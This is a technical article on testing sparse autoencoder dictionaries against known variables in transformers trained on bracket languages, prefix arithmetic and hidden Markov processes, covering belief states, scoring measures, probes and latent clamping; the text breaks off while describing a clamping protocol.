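# Testing sparse dictionaries on transformers trained on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

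## How a known grammar or hidden process tests a sparse dictionary

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and gives a probability to each possible next token. At every position it holds a vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Anything the network has computed about the text so far must be encoded in these activation vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to interpret them, and one of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its activation and its direction, is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing a person could name.

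That hope is hard to check on a large language model, because nobody has a list of what the model represents. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers therefore score dictionaries by proxies, such as how well a few latents predict the language or topic of a text. Chanin audited six of these proxies and found that two could give a dictionary a lower score the longer it had trained.

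Training on a simple artificial data source avoids part of the problem, because the experimenter writes the rules that generate the strings and can therefore list the candidate variables before examining the network.

### The procedure

The experimenter picks a generator, which is a set of probabilistic rules for producing strings, trains a small transformer to predict the next token of its output, and checks that the transformer predicts well. The experimenter then freezes the network, runs it on fresh strings, collects the activation vectors from some layer, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. The true values of the generator's variables are known at every position of every string, so the experimenter can look for latents whose activations follow those values.

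Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, ran the whole sequence on transformers with two blocks and 128 numbers per activation vector, and trained their dictionaries on the output of the first block. The small size of these models let them train many dictionaries and inspect the latents by hand.

### Grammars and hidden processes

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. Generation begins with a start symbol, here S, and goes on replacing symbols until only visible tokens remain. Three rules suffice for strings of matched brackets:

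- S → S S, with probability 0.25
- S → ( S ), with probability 0.25
- S →, with probability 0.5

To produce the string (()()), the grammar wraps S in a pair of brackets, splits the inner S in two and turns each half into an empty pair. The probability is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/64. Rules of this form produce nesting, because a bracket can close only after everything inside it has closed. The generating variables are the tree of rule applications and anything computed from it, such as nesting depth (the number of brackets still open at a given point).

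Menon and colleagues used three such grammars, which generate strings with two types of brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. They expected to find depth in the bracket language, a counter of missing expressions in the arithmetic language and parts of speech in the English fragment. They concede that each language has several equivalent formulations, and that they chose the variables that seemed most natural for a model producing text from left to right. Choosing which quantity to look for therefore still involves some judgement, even though the rules are known exactly.

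The other family of generators is the hidden Markov model (HMM). The process sits in one of a few hidden states and jumps at random between them, emitting a visible token at each step. Two tables define it:

$$E_{ix} = \Pr(\text{emit token } x \text{ when in state } i), \qquad T_{ij} = \Pr(\text{move to state } j \text{ when in state } i).$$

$E$ holds the emission probabilities, with one row per hidden state and one column per token, and $T$ holds the transition probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) keeps the two tables separate. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) combines them into one matrix per token, $T^{(x)}$, whose entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the emitted token and the next state are independent given the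 current state, $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ equals $E_{ix}T_{ij}$. Formal languages and hidden Markov processes overlap. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model with an infinite chain of states can also produce matched brackets.

### The belief state

It is tempting to take the hidden state as the variable a good predictor should represent. But the predictor never sees it. All the predictor has is the tokens so far, and these usually leave several hidden states possible. The best it can do is hold a probability for each of them, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. When a new token $x$ arrives, an ideal observer with belief $\eta$ (a row of probabilities that sum to one) updates by Bayes' rule:

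$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The numerator weights each way the process could have emitted $x$ by its probability, and dividing by the denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the result sum to one.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states: about to emit 0, about to emit 1, and about to emit the random bit. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the next two tokens are 0 and then 1, they must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, because the random bit is always followed by a 0. The random bit therefore comes next, and the belief is (0, 0, 1). If the tokens are instead 1 and then 0, two equally likely histories remain, and the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The process is in one definite state, but those two tokens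 are not enough to identify it.

Both beliefs give even odds on the next token but different odds on the one after it. After 0 then 1, the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 1 then 0, it is 1 with probability 3/4. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would therefore lose information it needs to predict the following token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state in general as a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that once you know it, the earlier tokens don't improve your forecast of the future.

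The latents should be compared with the belief, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the observed tokens. Scoring them against the sampled hidden state would penalize the dictionary for lacking information that no predictor could have. The belief should also use only the tokens the network has seen, so X compares each activation with the belief computed from the tokens before the one being predicted.

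With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle called the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens, so a network can't learn from the stream which one the experimenter used. Shai and colleagues argue that we should expect to find the belief states of the minimal model in the network, because these correspond to a canonical description of the process in terms of its possible futures.

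### Does the transformer predict well enough?

For a hidden Markov model, the ideal prediction has a closed form, which is the belief multiplied by the emission table. No model can achieve a lower average loss than this prediction, and X trained each transformer until its loss was within 0.02 nats per token of that minimum (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

Menon and colleagues used a looser criterion for their grammars, requiring that more than 99 per cent of the strings a transformer produces belong to the language. A network could meet this criterion and still get the probabilities wrong, for example by favouring short strings. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) provides generators for random grammars whose entropies, and therefore loss floors, can be computed exactly. In that paper, transformers trained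 on a grammar with many rules per symbol stayed at the loss of a predictor that uses only the last token while training time grew roughly a thousandfold. A dictionary trained on a network at that stage would have no latents for the earlier context, but this would not be a flaw in the dictionary.

### The sparse autoencoder

Given an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the autoencoder computes

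$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one number per latent, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$, in the simplest case a ReLU, sets the negative numbers to zero. The decoder then sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent's activation, to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Menon and colleagues gave their dictionaries one to eight times as many latents as the vector has entries, or 128 to 1,024 for their networks.

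Something has to keep most latents at zero, or the dictionary would be no easier to read than the vector it replaces. The older method adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer and weaker activations. TopK uses no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each position, with $k$ fixed in advance.

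Both objectives reward only accurate, sparse reconstruction of activation vectors. Neither includes the grammar, the hidden states, or even the transformer's predictions. If a latent follows nesting depth, that is because a depth direction happened to help reconstruct the activations with few active latents.

The encoder also limits what a dictionary can show. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats the autoencoder as a one-layer approximation to sparse coding, an older method that finds the best sparse code for each vector by optimization. The paper works out which shapes each nonlinearity can pick out. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it isolates a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK latents suit concepts that lie at different angles from the origin and occupy equal numbers of dimensions.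 A variable with another shape could be clearly present in the activations and still have no latent of its own.

### Generator, transformer, dictionary

The variable the generator used, the one the transformer computes and the one the dictionary shows can all differ. In the repeating process above, the generator used a definite hidden state, but we would expect a well-trained transformer to compute something like the belief. A dictionary might show neither, and instead contain several latents that are each active for some range of beliefs.

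The variable that the transformer itself uses is hard to identify because nobody observes it directly. Shai and colleagues trained a network on a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they agree). A linear map recovered the belief states poorly from any single layer but well from all layers joined together. A dictionary trained on one layer of that network might therefore miss the belief state, even though the network as a whole represents it. They also report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved this process perfectly without any linear representation of the beliefs. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the expected variable lies along directions a dictionary could find.

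*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) skips the transformer and constructs the activation vectors directly. It plants 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space and builds each sample by adding up a few randomly active ones, 34 on average. Because the directions are known, one can match each decoder column to a planted direction and measure the angle between them. No dictionary tested recovered the planted features fully. The best reached an F1 score (explained below) of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect, while supervised classifiers trained on the same kind of vectors averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Some of that gap probably comes from size, since the dictionaries had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because, they argue, dictionaries for real language models are always too narrow as well. The shortfall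 lies with the dictionary and its training, because there is no transformer that could have failed to represent the features.

A known grammar gives the value of each variable at each position, but unlike a test with planted vectors, it doesn't guarantee that the network's activations contain those variables. If no latent tracks nesting depth, the dictionary may have failed to separate a depth signal that is present, or the transformer may have solved its task some other way. The advantage of using a grammar is that the network learns its encoding through gradient descent, as real language models do, whereas planted vectors have exactly the linear form that sparse autoencoders assume.

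A linear probe, a regression trained on a variable's true values to predict it from the activation vector, helps show whether a failure lies in the dictionary or the transformer. If the probe succeeds where every latent fails, the variable was linearly readable from the activations and the dictionary did not isolate it. If the probe also fails, the transformer may lack the variable or represent it nonlinearly. Even a successful probe needs a control, because an untrained network already mixes recent tokens into its activations, and a regression can sometimes reconstruct the variable from those tokens. X therefore runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well on both networks, its success is not evidence that training put the variable there.

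### Recovered, missed and fragmented variables

A dictionary has recovered a variable if one latent tracks it closely on strings that the experimenter did not use to choose that latent. Separate strings are needed because the experimenter picks the best match from hundreds of latents, and some will fit a given sample by luck. A variable with several categories, such as part of speech, needs one latent per category. If several latents encode the variable jointly but none does so alone, the dictionary has fragmented it. When the variable is continuous and each latent is active in its own part of the range, the fragmentation is a tiling. The dictionary has missed the variable if neither a single latent nor a small group encodes it.

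Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, observes that latents that merely cover different regions of a shared variable can together form a triangle that looks like a belief simplex. Levinson therefore tests whether position inside the triangle predicts the next token better than any single latent in the group does. If it does not, the triangle is not evidence that the network holds a mixture of states.

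### The measures, on six tokens

Take the string (()()) from the three-rule grammar and two invented latents.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| Depth after the token | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Latent A looks like a detector for a depth of two or more. We can score this interpretation by **correlation**, using the Pearson coefficient between A's activations and a row that has 1 where the depth is at least two and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient is 0.92, and a value of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. Menon and colleagues score their latents this way, after a person has looked at examples and proposed what each latent stands for.

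**F1** depends only on whether a latent is active, not on how strongly. Latent A is active at three positions, including both positions of depth two, so its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8. The weak activation at position 5 lowers F1 more than it lowers the correlation, so the two measures can rank latents differently on real data.

Depth itself is a number, so the suitable measure is **R²**, the share of its variance that a linear fit explains. A fit from A alone gives 0.71, one from B alone gives 0.58, and one from both gives 0.93. This is a small example of fragmentation, because the two together predict depth better than either does alone, though six positions are far too few for a serious fit. R² becomes less informative as the number of latents in the fit grows, so that number should be reported with it. A linear fit on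 all the latents of a dictionary that reconstructs well can recover nearly anything that was linearly readable from the original vector, and a high R² is then little evidence that the dictionary separated the variable from the rest.

All of these measure association. **Clamping** tests whether the network uses the latent. The experimenter passes the activation vector through the autoencoder, fixes one latent at a chosen value, and runs the rest of the network on the altered reconstruction. Latent B is active only at depth zero, where a closing bracket would be illegal. Suppose the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.60 at a position inside an open bracket. If later layers use B to determine depth, forcing B to 1 should push that probability towards zero. If it falls only to 0.58, B has almost no effect on the model's prediction, even though it is a good indicator of depth.

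Menon and colleagues clamp a latent at eleven evenly spaced values, from minus its largest observed activation to plus that activation. They include negative values in case the latent varies inversely with the feature its label names. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can itself change the output, so the fair baseline is a run through the autoencoder with nothing clamped. With a hidden Markov model, one can also calculate what the altered output should be. If an intervention makes the network represent state $k$ with certainty, the network's next-token probabilities should match row $k$ of the emission table. X scores interventions on the activations by how far these probabilities are from that row.

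## Bracket strings: is nesting depth recovered?

Matched brackets are the simplest strings with nesting, and counting gives the depth at each point. Menon and colleagues (NAACL 2025) trained transformers on Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched strings over two types of bracket, then searched their dictionaries for latents that track depth. They used the same set-up for their arithmetic and English grammars.

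### The set-up shared by the three grammars

Menon and colleagues trained each transformer, which has four attention heads, for 70,000 iterations on freshly sampled strings, and each dictionary for 5,000 iterations. The dictionaries take the first block's output as input. At that point the model has applied attention to earlier tokens only once, so the vectors don't yet contain anything that takes a second round of attention to compute.

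The dictionaries differ in width and in how they enforce sparsity: some use an L1 penalty and others the TopK rule, each at several strengths. They also differ in normalisation, which means rescaling vectors to a standard size:

- Variant I normalises nothing.
- Variant II normalises the inputs and the decoder directions, and has a pre-bias, a learned vector that the autoencoder adds before encoding and subtracts after decoding.
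- Variant III normalises only the inputs.
- Variant IV normalises the inputs and the reconstructions.

The researchers looked for readable latents by hand instead of generating explanations with a language model, which might not have learned these grammars. They examined only dictionaries whose reconstructions kept most of the transformer's output valid.

### Depth and the stack

The Dyck-2 grammar has three symbols to rewrite:

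- S → S S, or B₁, or B₂
- B₁ → ( S ), or
- B₂ → [ S ], or [ ]

To check a string from left to right, you keep a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open with the most recent one on top. An opening bracket goes onto the stack. A closing bracket must match the top one and removes it. Depth is the length of the stack. For the string ([]()) the trace is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
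|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
| Stack after the token | ( | ( [ | ( | ( ( | ( | empty |
| Depth after the token | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | ] | ) | ) | ) | none |

After positions 2 and 4 the depth is the same, but the allowed closing bracket differs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the full rule for the next token. An opening bracket is legal unless the language has a depth limit and the string has reached it. A closing bracket is legal only if the depth is positive and it matches the most recent unclosed bracket. The string may end only at depth zero. Without a depth limit, legality therefore depends on whether the depth is zero and on the type of the innermost open bracket.

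Predicting the probabilities doesn't require the exact depth either. In a context-free grammar, the contents of a pair of brackets are independent of what surrounds the pair, so the chance that the innermost open bracket closes next depends on how many complete groups it already contains, not on how many brackets enclose it. If the strings come from these rules without a cap on length, an ideal predictor gives the same odds of closing at depth 10 as at depth 11.

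There is still reason to expect depth in the activations, even though the output hardly depends on it directly. The innermost open bracket is always the most recent opening bracket that brought the depth to its current value, so a transformer that has computed the depth at every position can find that bracket by attending to the latest opening bracket with a matching depth.

### The latents that turned up

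Menon and colleagues list four Dyck-2 latents with scores. They come from dictionaries with 1,024 latents, *k* = 128 and no normalisation.

| Explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Empty stack of the first bracket type | 0.925 |
| Empty stack of the second bracket type | 0.814 |
| All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 0.912 |

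The first latent comes closest to detecting depth, but it only separates depths of 11 and above from those below, so it doesn't distinguish depth 3 from depth 9. This gives at most one bit of information about depth, and less if the tokens are split unevenly. If a quarter of them were at depth 11 or more, it would give 0.81 bits. Menon and colleagues report that the threshold is usually above the mean depth, which was 8.3 in the case where they found a threshold of 11. Reading off the exact depth would require one such latent for every level. As explained above, the boundary between depths 10 and 11 makes no difference to an ideal predictor's next-token prediction.

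The two empty-stack latents are more informative about the next token. Presumably "empty stack" means that no bracket of the given type is open. If no square bracket is open but a round one is, the only legal closing bracket is round. But when both types are open, neither latent is active, so the two latents don't determine which closing bracket is legal. Suppose each bracket is round or square with equal probability, independently of the others. Then all *d* brackets on a stack are of one type with probability 2^(1−*d*), which is one half at depth two and 1/128 at depth eight. At typical depths in these strings, the two latents would therefore almost never determine the closing bracket.

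Even exact counts of open round and open square brackets would not determine which type of closing bracket can come next, because that depends on their order on the stack. Both counts are one after ( [ and after [ (, but the next closing bracket must be square in the first case and round in the second.

The fourth explanation joins three conditions, none of which anyone would have listed as a variable in advance, and it looks fitted to the examples. Someone who can combine conditions freely can reach a high correlation more easily than someone who must commit to "depth at least *n*", so I would give the 0.912 less weight than the 0.924.

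Another latent, shown in a figure without a score, links opening brackets to their closing partners, usually at low depths. Its activations fall into a few narrow ranges, and you can predict the activation at a closing bracket from the depth and activation at its opening partner. Depth alone would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the network has found each bracket's partner. A bracket and its partner always sit at the same level of nesting, so any latent whose activation depends only on that level and on whether the token opens or closes will show linked values. Menon and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that the activations maintain some form of counter, and the latents support that.

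No listed latent recovers depth by the definitions used so far. The listed latents cover one threshold and some conditions near zero, but none separates the levels in between. None represents the type of the innermost open bracket either, which determines which closing bracket is legal.

The dictionaries may have contained such a latent even though the list doesn't include one. Manual inspection can establish that a latent exists, but a person reading through 1,024 of them may overlook one or describe it in other terms. Because the stack is known at every position, a short program could correlate all 1,024 latents with "the innermost open bracket is round". A linear probe on the same activation vectors would then show whether this property can be linearly decoded from them.

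### A limit of 128 active latents in 128 dimensions

All four scored latents come from dictionaries that may use up to 128 latents at each position, and the activation vectors have only 128 entries. At that setting the TopK rule barely constrains the dictionary. To see why, take each entry $x_i$ of the vector and give it two latents, one for its positive part and one for its negative part:

$$z_i^{+} = \max(0, x_i), \qquad z_i^{-} = \max(0, -x_i), \qquad x_i = z_i^{+} - z_i^{-}$$

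This dictionary has 256 latents. At most one of each pair is active, so it never uses more than 128 at once, and it reconstructs every vector perfectly. But it doesn't help explain the network, because its latents are just the network's own coordinates. The same construction works after any rotation of the coordinates, so the training objective has perfect solutions whose latents point in arbitrary directions. A dictionary with 1,024 latents is more than large enough to contain one of these solutions.

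Training might not reach such a solution. Also, *k* is only an upper limit. The ReLU sets negative values to zero before the selection, so fewer than 128 latents may be active at a typical token. The average number of active latents would show how sparse these dictionaries were.

The correlations, such as the 0.924 between one latent and "depth 11 or more", hold regardless of how many other latents are active. But the result can't support the claim that sparsity separated depth from everything else. It would help to test how well the best of 1,024 random directions does after a ReLU, or whether the same latents appear at a much smaller *k*. The counter latent found for the arithmetic grammar is a stricter case, because its dictionary has *k* = 16.

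### How much depends on the training choices

Menon and colleagues also tested whether the transformer still works when the second block receives the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original vectors. They measured the percentage of generated strings that belong to the language. Without a dictionary, it is above 99% for every grammar.

| Grammar | Sparsity method | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
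| Dyck-2 | TopK | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | TopK | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| English | TopK | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |
| English | L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each figure is an average over all dictionary widths and all values of *k* or of the L1 penalty. A Dyck-2 score of 49.27 could therefore mean that every dictionary kept about half the strings valid, or that half the dictionaries worked almost perfectly and the rest failed. If the second is closer to what happened, and the dictionaries that failed had small *k*, then the readable Dyck-2 latents came from the large-*k* end of the range, where the sparsity constraint was weakest. The averages can't confirm this or rule it out, but it is a real possibility because only dictionaries with good reconstructions were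 inspected.

Validity is also a strict measure for long strings, because one wrong bracket makes the whole string invalid. With an error rate of 0.7 per cent per token, only about half of 100-token strings would be valid. The squared reconstruction error is more encouraging. For TopK, it fell as a power law as the dictionaries grew wider, but a small average error can still turn a square bracket into a round one.

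Dyck-2 does worst under TopK in three of the four variants, although Menon and colleagues rank it as the simplest of their grammars. A language with few rules can still be hard for a transformer. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) count Dyck-2 among the harder context-free languages. These are the languages on which transformers that repeat some of their layers gain most over transformers of fixed depth.

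L1 dictionaries scored near zero, and Menon and colleagues say that L1 consistently failed to yield interpretable latents. Their list contains an exception, an L1 latent in the arithmetic network that marks the last token of a string with a correlation of 0.984. The near-zero scores apply to the penalties they tried and to 5,000 iterations of training, so a weaker penalty or longer training might do better.

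Menon and colleagues relate this sensitivity to a result on image autoencoders by Locatello and colleagues, who proved that reconstruction alone can't identify the factors behind the data, because infinitely many entangled alternatives fit equally well. The table is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures whether the transformer still works with the reconstructions, and two dictionaries could both score 99 with quite different latents. A direct test would compare the latents of dictionaries that score equally well.

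### Several algorithms for one language

If a dictionary has no latent for the innermost bracket, the transformer may not have computed that variable at the point where the dictionary is applied. This is possible because quite different internal procedures can produce the same bracket strings.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages with a depth limit. They show that a second layer can finish the task even if the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In one of their constructions, the type of the last unmatched bracket appears only in the second layer. They also prove that even a transformer with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, can generate the language.

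Uniform attention can work because matched brackets can cancel. Suppose that each opening bracket contributes a vector that depends on its type and depth, and that its closing partner contributes the negative of that vector. The average over all tokens then contains only the unclosed brackets, each in a component reserved for its depth. The rest of the layer reads the component for the current depth, so the network predicts the innermost bracket correctly even though it gives every token equal attention. Wen and colleagues found very different attention patterns in trained networks that all reached 97 per cent accuracy or more.

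Other procedures don't compute depth. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction that recognises strings with one bracket type and a depth of at most two. Its first round marks every bracket that matches its immediate neighbour. In (())(()()) this removes the inner pairs and leaves ()(). The second round matches what remains, and the string is valid if no bracket is left over. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with a construction that keeps a running balance of opening and closing brackets. The matching procedure uses brackets to the right as well as the left, so a network that predicts text from left to right couldn't use it unchanged. But in a network that does use matching, a search for a depth latent could find nothing even though the network recognises the language perfectly.

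### What probes find in trained networks

Probes can recover nesting depth from small trained transformers. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer networks on strings with a single bracket type and on "shuffles" of two, four or six types. In a shuffle, each type must balance on its own but pairs may cross, so ([)] is legal. Separate counters are enough to recognise shuffles, but not Dyck-2. Classifiers trained on the networks' final vectors, even linear ones, predicted each counter with high accuracy. Their accuracy dropped to near chance when the researchers randomised the target values. This control rules out a probe that merely memorises its training data, but not the possibility that probes would do almost as well on an untrained network. Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that the networks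 use the counters.

Regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, allow a similar test, with the machine's state as the generating variable. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), the states were linearly separable in transformers that had learned two such languages perfectly. For a third language, the transformer never exceeded 98.3 per cent accuracy and the states were mixed together, so a dictionary's failure to separate them would not be evidence of a flaw in the dictionary.

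Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran the experiment closest to the Dyck-2 case in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-block transformers with one attention head per block on strings with 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18. In their main network, a linear probe's depth estimates correlated with the true values at 0.67. In the harder versions of the task, the probe explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variance in depth.

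They then tested which information the network uses. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. Blocking the second block's attention from each closing position to the innermost open bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

The first of these results may not rule out that the model uses depth. The probes read the output of the last block, and the description suggests that the researchers removed the depth directions there too. By then the second block's attention has already run, so the test would miss any use it made of depth. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such use: when they removed directions aligned with their probes from the vectors that determine where attention goes, the attention weight on the innermost open bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.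 Depth, or something related to it, may well help the model locate that bracket even if the model doesn't use it afterwards.

A third experiment helps show which activations a dictionary should be applied to. The researchers replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the vector at the closing position had no effect before the second block's attention and completely repaired the prediction after it. As they point out, the complete repair follows from the architecture. The lack of effect before the attention is more informative, because it means the first block's output at that position did not yet contain the type of the bracket to be closed.

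Menon and colleagues applied their dictionaries to exactly that output. If their transformers work in the same way, even a good dictionary could not have produced a latent for the innermost bracket's type at the position where it is needed for the prediction. This is an inference from Sharma's networks to Menon's, which have four heads per block, and one of Sharma's own training runs ended with the retrieval in the first block instead. Still, it is a more likely explanation for the latent's absence from the list than a failure of sparse coding.

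Searches found no later dictionary work from 2025 or 2026 on bracket, counter or regular languages, whether with sparse autoencoders, transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input) or crosscoders (which read several layers at once). The networks of Sharma and colleagues would be a good place to try a dictionary. A logistic regression on the last block's output identifies the type of the innermost open bracket with perfect accuracy, even on strings longer or deeper than those used in training. If a dictionary trained on the same vectors had no latent for the bracket type, it would have missed information that the vectors contain.

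## Prefix arithmetic: a counter that is found but does not steer

In the arithmetic grammar, a single number determines how many more expressions a string needs. Menon and colleagues found a latent that identifies one exact value of this number, then clamped the latent to test whether the network uses it.

The language, which they call Expr, consists of expressions in prefix notation. An operator comes before its arguments, so 3 + 7 becomes + 3 7. No brackets are necessary, because the number of arguments each operator takes determines where every expression ends. The rules are:

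- S → O, or D
- O → U S, or B S S, or T S S S
- D → one of ten digits
- U, B and T → one of three unary, binary or ternary operators

To parse a string from left to right, you count the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1, because the whole string is one missing expression. A symbol that takes $n$ arguments supplies one expression and asks for $n$ more:

$$c_0 = 1, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + n_t - 1$$

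The string is complete when the counter reaches 0. One of the prompts from the clamping experiment gives this trace (the number in a token's name only distinguishes symbols of the same kind, so un2 is a unary operator):

| Token | un2 | tern1 | dig8 | bin0 | tern2 | bin2 | bin2 | dig6 | dig7 | dig5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
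| Counter after the token | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Four expressions are still missing, and four digits would be the shortest way to supply them.

As with bracket depth, an ideal predictor needs little of the information in the counter. The next token always begins the leftmost missing expression, and the grammar chooses that expression's form with the same probabilities wherever it appears. Unless the generator caps string length, the next-token probabilities are the same at every counter value except 0, where the string must end.

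### Latents for one and for zero

The counter latent activates where exactly one more expression is needed, and its activations have a correlation of 0.972 with that condition. Its dictionary has 256 latents and allows at most 16 to be active at once, compared with 128 for the bracket latents. Even with this tighter limit, the TopK dictionaries without normalisation kept nearly all generated expressions valid on average.

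The other latent that Menon and colleagues list for Expr comes from an L1 dictionary with 1,024 latents and a penalty weight of 0.001. It marks the last token of a string with a correlation of 0.984, and they describe it as a latent for position. But if "last token" means the final digit and not a separate end marker, the latent also marks a counter of 0, the only value that changes the prediction.

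They list no latents for counter values of 2, 3 or more, possibly because a ReLU latent has only one flat boundary. If the network stores the counter as a graded quantity along some direction, that boundary can separate the lowest values from the rest, but it can't separate 3 from both 2 and 4. A latent for "1 or less" would differ from a latent for "exactly 1" only at the last token of each string, so the two would score almost the same on long strings. The dictionary may therefore have found a latent for the lowest counter values rather than a detector for each value.

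### From the latent to a counter

Menon and colleagues take the latent as strong evidence that the network computes a counter, because finding the same positions without one would be convoluted. They illustrate this with an algorithm that keeps no explicit counter. It marks a unary operator immediately. At a binary operator, it jumps to the last token of the first argument and marks it, and at a ternary operator, it does the same with the second argument. Then it moves to the next token.

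Their second prompt shows the difficulty with this comparison:

bin1 un1 tern1 bin2 dig0 dig7 dig0 bin1 dig3 dig7

The first token, bin1, is a binary operator, and its first argument takes up all nine remaining tokens. The "counter-free" algorithm should jump straight to the final dig7. But finding the end of the argument requires starting a count at 1 after bin1 and following it down to 0, so the jump itself uses a counter.

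A procedure with no counting at all would repeatedly collapse any operator whose arguments are all digits into a single digit. Each round would presumably need another layer of attention, but the dictionary is applied after only one block. Counting is therefore the likelier explanation except for shallow expressions, though this argument depends on what one block can do, not on the contrast with the algorithm.

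Better evidence for counting comes from an older experiment on a close relative of Expr. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) studied Boolean expressions in prefix notation, which need the same counter. The paper first showed how one attention layer can compute it. The layer gives every earlier token equal weight, each symbol contributes its number of arguments minus one, and a start symbol contributes 1. The average is then the counter divided by the length of the string so far.

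In a small trained network, attention was close to uniform, and the attention output correlated with the counter-to-length ratio at about 0.99. A ternary operator contributed almost three times as much as a unary one. Taken literally, the construction predicts contributions of 2 and 0 rather than 3 and 1, but the discrepancy is harmless because averaging the numbers of arguments gives the same quantity plus a constant.

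So a trained network can represent the counter as a graded value after a single layer of attention. This is only an analogy for Menon's network. An untrained control would matter here because attention in a freshly initialised transformer is usually nearly uniform, so a linear probe could probably read the counter-to-length ratio before any training. A latent for exactly one missing expression is more specific than that ratio, but Menon and colleagues don't report how well the best latent would score on an untrained copy of the network.

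### The clamping protocol

To find out whether the network uses the latent, Menon and colleagues give it an unfinished expression and let it continue. The intervention works as follows:

1. Run the first block on the tokens so far and encode the activation vector at each position.
2. Set the chosen latent to the clamp value at every position and leave the other latents unchanged.
3. Decode the result, and pass only this reconstruction to the second block.
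4. Sample the next token from the output, add it to the string and start again.

The clamp values are scaled by $v_{\max}$, the latent's largest absolute activation over 1,280 sequences. For Expr, they report results for clamping at $-v_{\max}$, 0 and $v_{\max}$. They expected a high value to make the network write only one more expression even if more were missing, and a low value to make it write several or stop immediately. They also allowed that the effects of high and low values might be swapped.

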